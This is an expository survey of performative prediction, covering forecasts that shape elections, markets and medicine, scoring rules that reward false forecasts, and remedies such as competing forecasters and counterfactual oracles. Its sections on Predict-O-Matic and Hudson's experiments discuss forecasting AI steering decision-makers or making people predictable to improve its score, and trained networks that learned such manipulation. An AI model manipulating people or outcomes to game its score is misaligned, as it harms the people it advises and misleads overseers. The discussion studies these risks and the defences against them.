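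Forecasters in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning, and she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than 1 percent each. Westwood and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may have contributed to her loss. But in their game, players on the leading and trailing teams responded alike, and if supporters of both candidates stay at home in equal proportion, turnout falls without changing the winner. The argument about 2016 therefore depends on who saw the forecasts. The websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences, but this is only circumstantial evidence.

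The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?*, reviewed the dispute that followed. Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in the first experiment were underconfident. When told that the chance of winning was 87 percent, they did put it at about 70, but they also overestimated the margin, so the experiment doesn't settle which mistake affects turnout.

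Oleg Urminsky, who had found the same misreading of probabilities in his own research with Lucy Shen, pooled four studies with 854 people and found that forecasts had no significant effect on whether they intended to vote. Westwood's team replied that saying you intend to vote takes no effort. In their own survey, 93 percent of people said they would vote, which left little room for forecasts to make a difference. Urminsky also argued that people misread probabilities only slightly in close races, and that in lopsided races, where they misread them badly, a great many people would have to stay at home to change the result. Gelman thought the evidence on intentions was too noisy to show anything, and said he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

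The findings on policies and on turnout are compatible. People learn from a poll what others think of a policy, which may influence their own opinion. They learn less about that from the probability that the policy will pass, but it does suggest whether one more vote would matter. A probability could therefore keep people from voting without changing their opinions. The game supports this only for small sums of money, and the early result on opinions doesn't prove that there was no effect.

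### Turnout in real elections

Gerber and colleagues ran two experiments during American elections for governor. In 2010, they showed voters in 13 states the recent poll with either the narrowest or the widest margin. Voters who saw the narrow margin came to expect a closer race, but official records showed that they were no more likely to vote. In 2014, the researchers mailed similar information to about 80,000 households. They again found no significant effect and could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points.

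Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) studied 52 Swiss referendums in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* and found instead that closer polls raised turnout. The canton of Geneva counts the postal votes that arrive each day, and the last national poll usually came out 11 days before the vote. When that poll was closer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between polls), turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. The rise began before political advertising increased, so advertising can't explain it. Places that leaned towards the trailing side responded more, an underdog effect. In simulations, different polls would have reversed the results of several referendums, though this depends on assumptions about how the effect carries over to the whole country.

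The two sets of results may differ because American voters in both groups could see plenty of other polls before election day. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the groups may no longer have had different expectations by the time they decided whether to vote. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gerber and colleagues also found no effect on intentions immediately after people saw the poll. Another possibility is that polls work largely through conversation and social pressure. When a whole country hears that a vote will be close, people discuss it and urge each other to take part, which a postcard to one household can't reproduce. For a forecaster who publishes to everyone, the Swiss result is probably the better guide, at least in similar votes.

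Larger effects come from exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted. Until 2005, France's western overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the mainland result. A reform then moved their voting to the day before the mainland's. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used this change to estimate that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. In 2017, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while people in France were still voting, and *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that this reduced turnout by 3 to 4 points. An exit poll comes close to announcing the result, so an ordinary forecast would probably have a smaller effect.

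### Prices that follow a formula

On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight accidentally tested the influence of forecasts on markets. Its live forecast, based on partial vote counts, briefly and wrongly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives. The mistake didn't change any votes, but Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50 percent, while yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders may have misread the same counts themselves, but little other news could explain the jump.

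A formula may have affected the options market for much longer. An option to buy a share gives its owner the right to do so at a set price until a set date. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for what an option should cost, based on the share's price and volatility, the set price, the time left and the interest rate. An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. Traders used the formula to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive. They bought the cheap ones and sold the expensive ones, which pushed market prices towards the prices the formula gave.

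The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options had "made itself true", as De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) put it in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*. But the formula has fit prices less well since the stock market crash of October 1987. Options that protect against steep falls have usually cost more than it implies when it uses the same volatility for every option.

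MacKenzie later distinguished several grades of *performativity*, the power of a theory to affect what it describes. In generic performativity, people use the theory. In effective performativity, their use of it changes what happens. In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, their use of it makes the world more like the theory. In counterperformativity, it makes the world less like the theory. A possible example of counterperformativity is portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory that required investors to sell shares as prices fell. Many people think these sales worsened the 1987 crash, producing the kind of sudden fall that the formula assumes will not occur.

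There is strong historical evidence that traders used the formula, but we cannot observe how the Chicago market would have developed without it. Cheaper trading and faster computers might have brought prices closer to the formula anyway. Effective performativity is therefore easier to establish than how much of the fit the formula produced.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described how a model can become wrong when a government bases policy on it, even if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. Suppose also that people have expected 2 percent inflation for decades. In the records, unemployment will then equal 6 minus half the inflation rate.

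An economist who relies on those records will predict that 4 percent inflation would lower unemployment to 4 percent. If the government adopts a policy of 4 percent inflation, people will eventually expect it, and unemployment will return to 5 percent. The relation in the records was real, but it depended on the old policy.

Lucas wanted economists to model how people form expectations and make decisions, since past correlations may not hold once people react to a new policy. King and Mertens exclude economics from their criticism of self-fulfilling prophecies because economists already account for such reactions. But economists can't tell from the Lucas critique how far any particular relation will shift, so they still have to measure it.

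### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a public estimate of the event's probability. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that these prices can influence events when donors, journalists and party officials treat them as a shared reference point, but expects that they rarely affect voters directly. After Joe Biden debated Donald Trump in June 2024, the odds of Biden withdrawing rose on Polymarket from about 19 percent to about 50 percent by the next day. Biden withdrew in July. The debate could explain both the rise in the odds and the withdrawal, and Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused the panic in Biden's party.

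Nechepurenko proposes an index of how much social force a price move should have. The index is higher when the move lasts, when traders mostly push in the same direction and when many traders take part. The price of a bet on Trump rose by about 11 cents on the dollar after the debate but fell most of the way back within four hours. It rose by about the same amount after the attempt to assassinate him in July and stayed there, so the index predicts that the second move had more influence. But Nechepurenko didn't measure whether donors or journalists responded more to the second move. He also had to assume a value for one part of the index.

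To show that a market changes events, researchers would need price movements unrelated to the news. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports a large field experiment, mainly on the site Manifold, on whether traders can manipulate prices. Such experiments could provide those movements, but this one was about effects on prices, not on events.

Bettors may also try to change an event to win. Santa Clara University's *Prediction markets news reporting and ethical stakes* mentions people who have tried to influence outcomes or pressed journalists to confirm or deny that something happened. Fortune (2026) reports that one Polymarket account bet more than $30,000 on the departure of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro just before US forces captured him in January 2026, and won more than $400,000. The timing of that bet is not evidence that it influenced the raid. If the bettor had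 inside information, the planned raid led to the bet. So far, the case that prediction markets change the events they price rests on plausible mechanisms and individual episodes.

### Epidemics, medicine and misleading track records

In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the epidemic. A week later the government ordered a lockdown. Far fewer people died in the following months, but this didn't refute the projection, which had assumed no such response. It is unknown how much influence the projection had, because reports from Italian hospitals were alarming ministers and the public at the same time, and many people had already begun to stay at home.

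Medical models guide decisions about individual patients, so the route from forecast to outcome is shorter. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can give them extra care. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a high risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment. Suppose that each model flags 100 patients, with these invented results:

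| | Readmission model | Mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted event if staff ignore the forecast | 40 return | 60 die |
| Predicted event if staff act on it | 15 return | 95 die |
| Effect on patients | 25 avoid a return | 35 more die |
| Share of warnings that come true | Falls from 40 to 15 percent | Rises from 60 to 95 percent |

The harmful model now looks much more reliable than the helpful one. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in 2025 that this can happen even when a model ranks patients well by risk, a standard test of accuracy. They also showed that if a model's probabilities match outcomes equally well before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed those outcomes and so was of no use for the decisions it was meant to guide. A hospital can learn more by showing the forecast to a random half of its doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with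 those of the other doctors' patients.

Forecasts can also change the records people use to judge them. King and Mertens describe software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send more patrols there, the patrols record more offences, and the prediction appears correct even if the amount of crime hasn't changed.

### The ethical complaint

King and Mertens object to self-fulfilling prophecies partly because the outcome hides the forecaster's mistake, as the sociologist Robert Merton had already noted. A lender that wrongly rates someone as a bad risk may charge so much interest that the person defaults. Nobody then has an obvious reason to investigate, and if the lender uses the default to train its next model, that model can repeat the mistake. The lender is also hard to hold accountable, because its forecast came true.

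The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a related complaint in her 2026 book *Prophecy, Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future*. According to Wilser's summary in *When AI Forecasts Become Self-Fulfilling (and Who This Hurts)*, she argues that AI systems used in hiring, lending and insurance can shape the outcomes they are supposed to measure. A rejected applicant, for example, may never get the chance to prove the prediction wrong. She therefore considers predicting people far more ethically fraught than predicting the weather.

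But people often make forecasts in order to change the outcome. The readmission model is useful because its warnings help prevent the readmissions it predicts, and an epidemic projection may be useful for the same reason. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that institutions should judge a model by whether it produces the effects they want, compared with their previous practice, and that the people affected should help decide what those effects are. This answers the objection that forecasts should not influence anything. It does not answer King and Mertens's complaint, because a lender that checks only the accuracy of its forecasts will not discover how they have affected borrowers.

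### Where the effect is large, small or unknown

Ordinary polls have had small effects on opinion, and their effects on turnout have ranged from no detected effect to about a point over several days, which can still decide a close vote. Exit polls published before voting ends have had much larger effects. In medicine, a forecast can matter greatly to a patient when doctors base treatment on it, but the size of the effect depends on the treatment and on how closely the doctors follow the model. For prediction markets and pandemic projections, nobody has yet separated the influence of the forecast from that of the news behind it.

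## Training and rewarding forecasters whose forecasts have effects

Lenders, hospitals and websites usually train a model on past cases, use it for a while, and then retrain it on newer cases, some of which turned out as they did because of the earlier model. Forecasters who earn money or reputation for accuracy also help to produce the outcomes that decide their scores, because their announcements affect what happens. As a result, retraining may never settle on a stable model, and a forecaster can sometimes get a better score by giving a false forecast.

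### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a source the model can't affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that gave the field its name. Their framework has five parts:

- θ (theta) stands for the numbers that define a model, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a case z.
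- D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once someone has put model θ to use.
- The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on D(θ), the data that it helped to produce.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. This compares each model on the data that it would itself produce.

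Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose that a video's average watch time is 10 + 0.5θ minutes when the platform predicts θ minutes. Each time the platform retrains its model to minimise squared error on the latest watch times, the new prediction is their average. If the first prediction is 0, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and later ones approach 20. A prediction of 20 is stable, because people then watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes.

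Suppose a navigation app predicts that the main road will be θ minutes slower than a side road. Drivers avoid the road predicted to be slower, so the actual difference is 10 − 1.2θ. Starting again from 0, retraining gives predictions of 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 and 15.9. After each retraining, most drivers take the slower road, and the errors keep growing, as they did for the pollster whose corrections overshot. The stable prediction is about 4.5 minutes.

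Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The video platform has an ε of 0.5, and the navigation app has an ε of 1.2.

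Even when a model's influence is weak, retraining may never settle if the loss has the wrong shape. In one counterexample, the model is a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is lowest at −1 when the average outcome is positive and at 1 when it is negative. When the model is 1, outcomes average slightly above zero, so retraining moves it to −1. Outcomes then average slightly below zero, and retraining moves it back to 1. This cycle continues forever, however weak the influence is.

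An operator whose model has too much influence can add a penalty for large predictions, a technique called *regularisation*. Hardt shows that a penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so retraining converges if the slope of the reaction is smaller in size than 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the navigation app's predictions settle at 3.7 minutes, but the main road is then about 5.6 minutes slower, so the predictions are stable but permanently wrong. This error may not matter to the video platform. If its influence is equally strong for every video, a suitable penalty makes each prediction settle at the same multiple of the video's underlying quality, so the videos are still ranked correctly.

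Hardt also shows that the operator can calculate the stable prediction after two rounds of retraining, even if further rounds would diverge. When the app raised its prediction from 0 to 10, the outcome fell from 10 to −2. The slope is therefore −12/10, or −1.2, and the stable prediction is 10/2.2, or about 4.5. This works only if drivers' reactions are linear in the prediction and don't change between rounds, and if the app has enough data to measure the averages accurately.

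Researchers have extended the convergence results to many other settings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey describes proofs for several models that retrain at the same time, for people who lose trust in a model after it makes mistakes, and for models that learn partly from earlier models' output, if the share of such output is small enough. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that in the original framework the world reacts to every model as if it were the first. Borrowers who have learned how a bank's last model worked will react differently to the next one, and newer versions of the framework allow for this.

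### Why the best score can go to a false forecast

A stable model corresponds to a correct public forecast, the fixed point of the reaction function, but an optimal model may give incorrect forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If the chance of heads is 60 percent plus a fifth of the predicted chance, a prediction of 75 percent is stable, because the chance of heads is then also 75 percent. Its average squared error is 0.1875. A prediction of 83 percent is wrong, because it makes the chance about 77 percent, but its average squared error is lower, at about 0.183. It scores better because it moves the coin's chance of heads further from 50 percent, making the coin easier to predict.

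Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimum typically more desirable than a stable model, because it has the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable if the loss measures something that matters in itself, such as the money a bank loses on bad loans. If the loss measures only prediction error, a model can also reduce it by making people more predictable, which may not be good for them. The optimum is also harder to recognise. One can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes, but checking whether it is optimal would require knowing how every other model would do on the data that it would produce.

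A human forecaster's score creates the same incentive. The *Brier loss* is (1 − p)² if an event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the announced probability. If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is one half. The second measures the forecaster's error. A forecaster who can't affect q controls only the second term and does best by announcing p = q, which makes the Brier loss a proper scoring rule. But one who can affect q may be able to reduce the first term by more than the second grows.

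Suppose an official forecaster announces that a fuel shortage has probability p. Some drivers respond by filling their tanks, which makes the chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5p.

| Announced probability | Resulting chance | Unpredictability | Error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
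| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The only correct announcement is 40 percent, but announcing 0 percent scores best, even though a shortage then happens a fifth of the time. In this case, the false forecast also prevents some shortages. But if the chance were 0.3 + 0.5p, the correct announcement would be 60 percent. Announcing 100 percent would score best, even though it would raise the chance of a shortage to 80 percent, because the score rewards making the outcome more predictable, whether or not that outcome is good.

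Using another proper scoring rule helps only partly. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Under this rule, the forecaster in the first example scores best by announcing about 18 percent, even though the true chance would then be about 29 percent.

### How far the reports can stray

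Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way for some reaction function, even among functions with a single fixed point and a slope below 1. They also showed that if the scoring rule and reaction function are smooth, and the reaction function is drawn at random from a wide enough range, the best-scoring report has zero chance of being correct unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

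They then worked out that, for an event with two outcomes and a Brier score, the best-scoring report can differ from the true chance by at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. With a slope of 0.5, as in the fuel example, the limit is 25 percentage points. The forecaster who announces 0 is wrong by 20, but some reactions with that slope reach the limit. The researchers also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The distance between the reported and true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, averaged 0.10. The outcome in these cases depended entirely on the forecast, so they indicate how large the error can be rather than its usual size.

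If someone knows a limit on how steeply an event's probability changes with the forecast, they can design a scoring rule for two outcomes that makes the best-scoring report as close to correct as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule must punish errors at some probabilities far more than at others. They note that one might have to offer a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

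Another solution is to stop the forecaster from considering its influence. In ordinary retraining, the computer treats the latest data as fixed and looks for the prediction that fits them best, without comparing the outcomes that different predictions would cause. If the process settles, it settles on a correct forecast, and if several forecasts would be correct, the starting point determines which one it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly found that in a model of a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the price comes close to a fixed point because no trader gains much by moving it.

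In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

### Predict-O-Matic

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster knows how people will react. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked whether a machine might end up influencing people even if nobody designed it to. His short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine whose makers want only accurate predictions. People trust it, so if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. It ends up interfering with the world in ways its makers never intended.

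*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen to a real AI system. The system might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Its developers, or the market, might keep the versions that score well and discard the rest. Or a system trained only on historical data might start to use its influence once it has any. Hudson repeats the remark that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one" to illustrate where a preference for predictable outcomes could lead.

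*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (Maxwell, 2019) argues that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Maxwell calls current learning algorithms dualists because they treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a box called Predict-O-Matic, but the machine would not recognise the box as itself. It also could not use its prediction as an input, because it would not have made the prediction yet. Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who checks, before publishing a column, whether it will still be true once investors have read it. This check is an extra step that a machine would not perform unless it had been given the ability.

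The replies raised two objections. The commenter evhub argued that training favours simple models, and that a machine that needs to represent itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to model them. It would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code. Lukas Finnveden objected that if developers train the machine on outcomes that its predictions affected, any version that happens to find fixed points will look more accurate, so training will select it. Finnveden agreed with Maxwell about a machine that learns only from data it could not affect and then stays unchanged.

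Demski replied that a machine can reach a fixed point without searching for one. His example is a person who often asks the machine what they will do, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next predictions reinforce them. The video platform's predictions reach 20 minutes in much the same way, even though nothing in the calculation represents the platform.

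Maxwell conceded much of this in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, which describes three more routes to a fixed point:

1. The machine believes that some predictor, perhaps another machine, is always right. If it revises its account of the future until every part is consistent, it will keep adjusting that predictor's forecast until the forecast would come true.
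2. The machine simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and stops. The next copy out predicts what happens after that failure. Each further copy predicts how people would react to the previous copy's prediction, which may bring the forecast a step closer to a fixed point.
3. People ask the same question again and again, and each time the machine takes into account how they reacted to its last answer.

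A machine that reaches a fixed point in one of these ways at least gives a correct forecast. It would be more worrying if the machine chose among several correct forecasts, or gave a false one, to improve its score. This can happen only if something compares scores after the predictions have had their effects. A machine that plans could make that comparison, and so could a training process that keeps whatever scored well, even if the machine doesn't represent itself. Finnveden's question about where the training data come from therefore seems more important than whether the machine represents itself.

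### Forecasts conditional on the reaction

If a forecast changes the outcome only by changing what someone does, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each action that person might take. Boeken and colleagues propose this for an epidemic that officials can prevent by ordering social distancing. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for different levels of pollution.

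The remedy is guaranteed to work only if the conditions cover every route from the forecast to the outcome. Using a diagram of what causes what, Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists in every world that fits the diagram if and only if holding the stated reaction fixed blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. Suppose a frightening forecast also keeps people at home before officials decide anything. The number of cases if officials issue no order then still depends on the forecast. A correct forecast may still be possible, but it is no longer guaranteed.

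Hudson gives an everyday example of such a leak. A professor asks for forecasts of how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. The forecaster can still influence what the professor orders, because predicting that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to choose something cheap. The professor could ask about every dish at every restaurant, but the list would soon become very long.

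### Branches that nobody takes

Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to cheat. Suppose a patient is choosing between surgery, which works half the time, and medication, which works a quarter of the time. The patient will take whichever treatment has the better forecast, and the forecaster will be scored only on that treatment, using the Brier score. Honest forecasts lead to surgery and an expected loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives surgery a 20 percent chance and medication its true 25 percent, the patient takes the medication, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Boeken and colleagues adapt these numbers from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who discovered the problem in 2010.

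The forecaster's lie about surgery goes unpenalized, because a score compares a forecast with an outcome, and surgery that never took place has no outcome. Other patients' surgical results would help check the forecast only if those patients were similar enough to this one. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every branch that could occur once the forecaster has given it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the others. The forecast in the example is observationally correct, but it leads the patient to the worse treatment. Hudson describes Othman and Sandholm's general result that, if a decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster leads them to the option they would really prefer.

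Boeken and colleagues prove that even the forecast for the branch taken may be wrong. Suppose a hospital manager opens a new ward only if the forecaster gives it exactly a 20 percent chance of overcrowding. The true chance is 10 percent, while the old ward has a 50 percent chance. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital keeps using the old ward and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster announces 20 percent for the new ward, the expected loss is only 0.10, although the forecast is wrong about the ward that opens. Because they allow for any decision rule, Boeken and colleagues conclude that no ordinary scoring rule with varying scores ensures correct forecasts in general, even if every branch has some chance of occurring. Real decision-makers seldom follow such odd rules. The remedies that work all restrict how people decide, give the scorer more information or add forecasters.

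### Changing what the forecaster earns

One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the payment depends only on whether the patient recovers, the forecaster has no reason to steer the patient away from surgery. But a forecaster who gives surgery a 99 percent chance will earn as much as one who gives it 50 percent, since both lead to the same choice. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy solves this, provided the bonus is too small to make recommending a worse treatment worthwhile. Whoever sets the bonus must know the smallest difference in value between the options. They must also put a number on how good each outcome is, which is harder for a government's decisions than for a patient's recovery.

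Another remedy is to choose partly at random. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that this can make honest conditional forecasts the best strategy if every option has some chance of being chosen. The scorer divides each score by the probability of the option taken, so the forecaster gains nothing by making an easily forecast option more likely. Hudson objects that people can't be expected to commit to taking terrible options, even rarely. They would also need to know the exact probability of each choice.

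Boeken and colleagues' own proposal is to charge the forecaster only for error and not for the unpredictability of the event. In the fuel example, announcing 0 would then cost 0.04 and announcing 40 percent would cost nothing. The difficulty is that the scorer doesn't know the true chance. With n independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, the scorer can use the share f of cases in which the event happened and charge

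(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck, so on average the penalty equals the squared error. For example, if the forecaster announces 0 before ten similar weekends and shortages occur on two of them, the penalty is 0.04 − 0.16/9, or about 0.02. With conditional forecasts, the scorer makes the same calculation within each branch that occurs.

This method works however the forecast affects the outcome, as long as a correct forecast exists. If there are several correct forecasts, each receives an average penalty of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one. But the scorer needs at least two outcomes for each branch, produced under the same conditions by the same forecast. That is possible for weekly fuel forecasts or for groups of similar patients, but not for a presidential election. The method also does not score forecasts for branches that never occur.

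### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and reward each one only for beating the others. Each forecaster's score is their ordinary score minus the others' average, so the scores add up to zero. If an option that is easy to predict makes everyone more accurate, nobody gains from it.

Suppose that two forecasters both give surgery a 20 percent chance of success and medication 25 percent. The patient takes medication, and the forecasters score equally. One of them could do better by reporting the true chance for surgery, which is 50 percent. Under Hudson's simplest rule, the patient believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so the patient would now choose surgery. The honest forecaster's expected Brier loss would be 0.25 and the other's 0.34, a lead of 0.09 for the honest one. The same competition discourages exaggeration. If one forecaster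 gives medication a 90 percent chance, the patient takes it, and a rival who gave the true 25 percent has a much better expected score.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the decision-maker takes the option they would really prefer, and every forecaster is honest about it. Any scoring rule that achieves this without favouring particular outcomes, options or forecasters must also be zero-sum. The method works even for long lists of options, such as the professor's dishes. The decision-maker can divide the list in half, compare the halves and repeat with the better half, so that a thousand options require only about ten comparisons.

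Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training took account of how predictions changed the decision-maker's choice, so it could reward manipulation. Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the chosen actions. But their accuracy across all actions improved early on and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. Competing networks kept improving on both measures. Competition also removed much of the manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

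The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew more about medication than the others would have a reason to get the patient to choose it, because the extra knowledge would bring a higher score. Slight differences between competing predictions caused no dishonesty in one version of the experiment, but Hudson identifies unequal information as the main unsolved theoretical problem. Competition also doesn't fully solve the problem of untaken branches. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about them, but small lies usually carry no penalty. A decision-maker could discourage these lies by always choosing an option on which the forecasters disagree, but then even the slightest honest disagreement would make the choice practically random.

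### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

The remaining remedy is to score forecasts only when they cannot affect the outcome. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, a machine that predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. After the machine makes a prediction, a random device occasionally hides it from everyone until the outcome is known. People can read the other predictions, but the machine is scored only on the hidden ones, so it has no incentive to influence what people do.

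Maxwell's follow-up suggests asking Predict-O-Matic a similar question, namely what will happen if people ignore its predictions and take no action. The answer may be impossible to check, because people may never ignore the predictions. The counterfactual oracle addresses this by hiding some of its predictions and scoring only those. If it hides one prediction in a hundred, 99 percent of its predictions produce no score, and people have to manage without the hidden one even if they badly need it.

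The hiding must also be complete, because if people read similar predictions from a second machine, those could still make the first machine's prediction come true. Even an honest answer only forecasts what will happen if it stays private, so publishing it can make it wrong. In the fuel example, the oracle would correctly answer 20 percent, but publishing that figure would raise the chance of a shortage to 30 percent.

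## Reasoners that hold beliefs about a world containing themselves

The impossibility proofs about contrarian devices concern predictions that must be right every time. A reasoner that gives up certainty can assign probabilities to claims about a world that contains it and revise them as evidence arrives. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when such beliefs can be consistent and when they become accurate.

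### Bayesian prediction and the grain of truth

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and gives each a weight, called its prior probability. After every observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowers the others. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1000. Whatever happens, the reasoner's probability for the whole record is then at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gave it. Spread over 10,000 days, that factor of 1,000 is less than a tenth of a percent per day. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the reasoner's forecasts of the entire future will almost certainly approach those of the true hypothesis. The world can change over time, but the true hypothesis must be among those the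 reasoner considers, a condition called the *grain of truth*.

Ray Solomonoff proposed a set of hypotheses covering every pattern a computer program can generate. In *Solomonoff induction*, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its weight, so a 20-bit hypothesis has a weight of about one millionth. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an imaginary agent, AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's weights to predict what will follow each possible action and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

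No program can carry out either method exactly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, under some assumptions, but is not computable itself. None of the worlds it considers could contain it, so it is an external reasoner.

### How the true world drops out of the set

A version of the contrarian lamp shows why a reasoner inside the world has more trouble. Suppose the lamp can calculate the reasoner's forecast and lights only if the reasoner gives lighting a probability below 50 percent. The reasoner then never gives more than 50 percent to what happens, so after ten rounds, its probability for the whole sequence of outcomes is at most 1/1024.

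If the set had included this lamp with a weight of 1/1000, the reasoner's probability for the record could never have fallen below 1/1000. It did fall below that, so the lamp cannot have had that weight. More rounds would rule out any smaller weight in the same way, so the set cannot include the lamp at all. Solomonoff induction avoids the problem only because no ordinary lamp could calculate its forecasts.

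AIXI's predictions may never become accurate even against an opponent that isn't contrarian. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI's set of hypotheses excludes any world containing another AIXI, because the other agent isn't computable either.

Economists encountered the same difficulty in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players in a repeated game each have a grain of truth, meaning they give nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the others use.

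*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. This response is itself one of the strategies that each player believes the other might follow.

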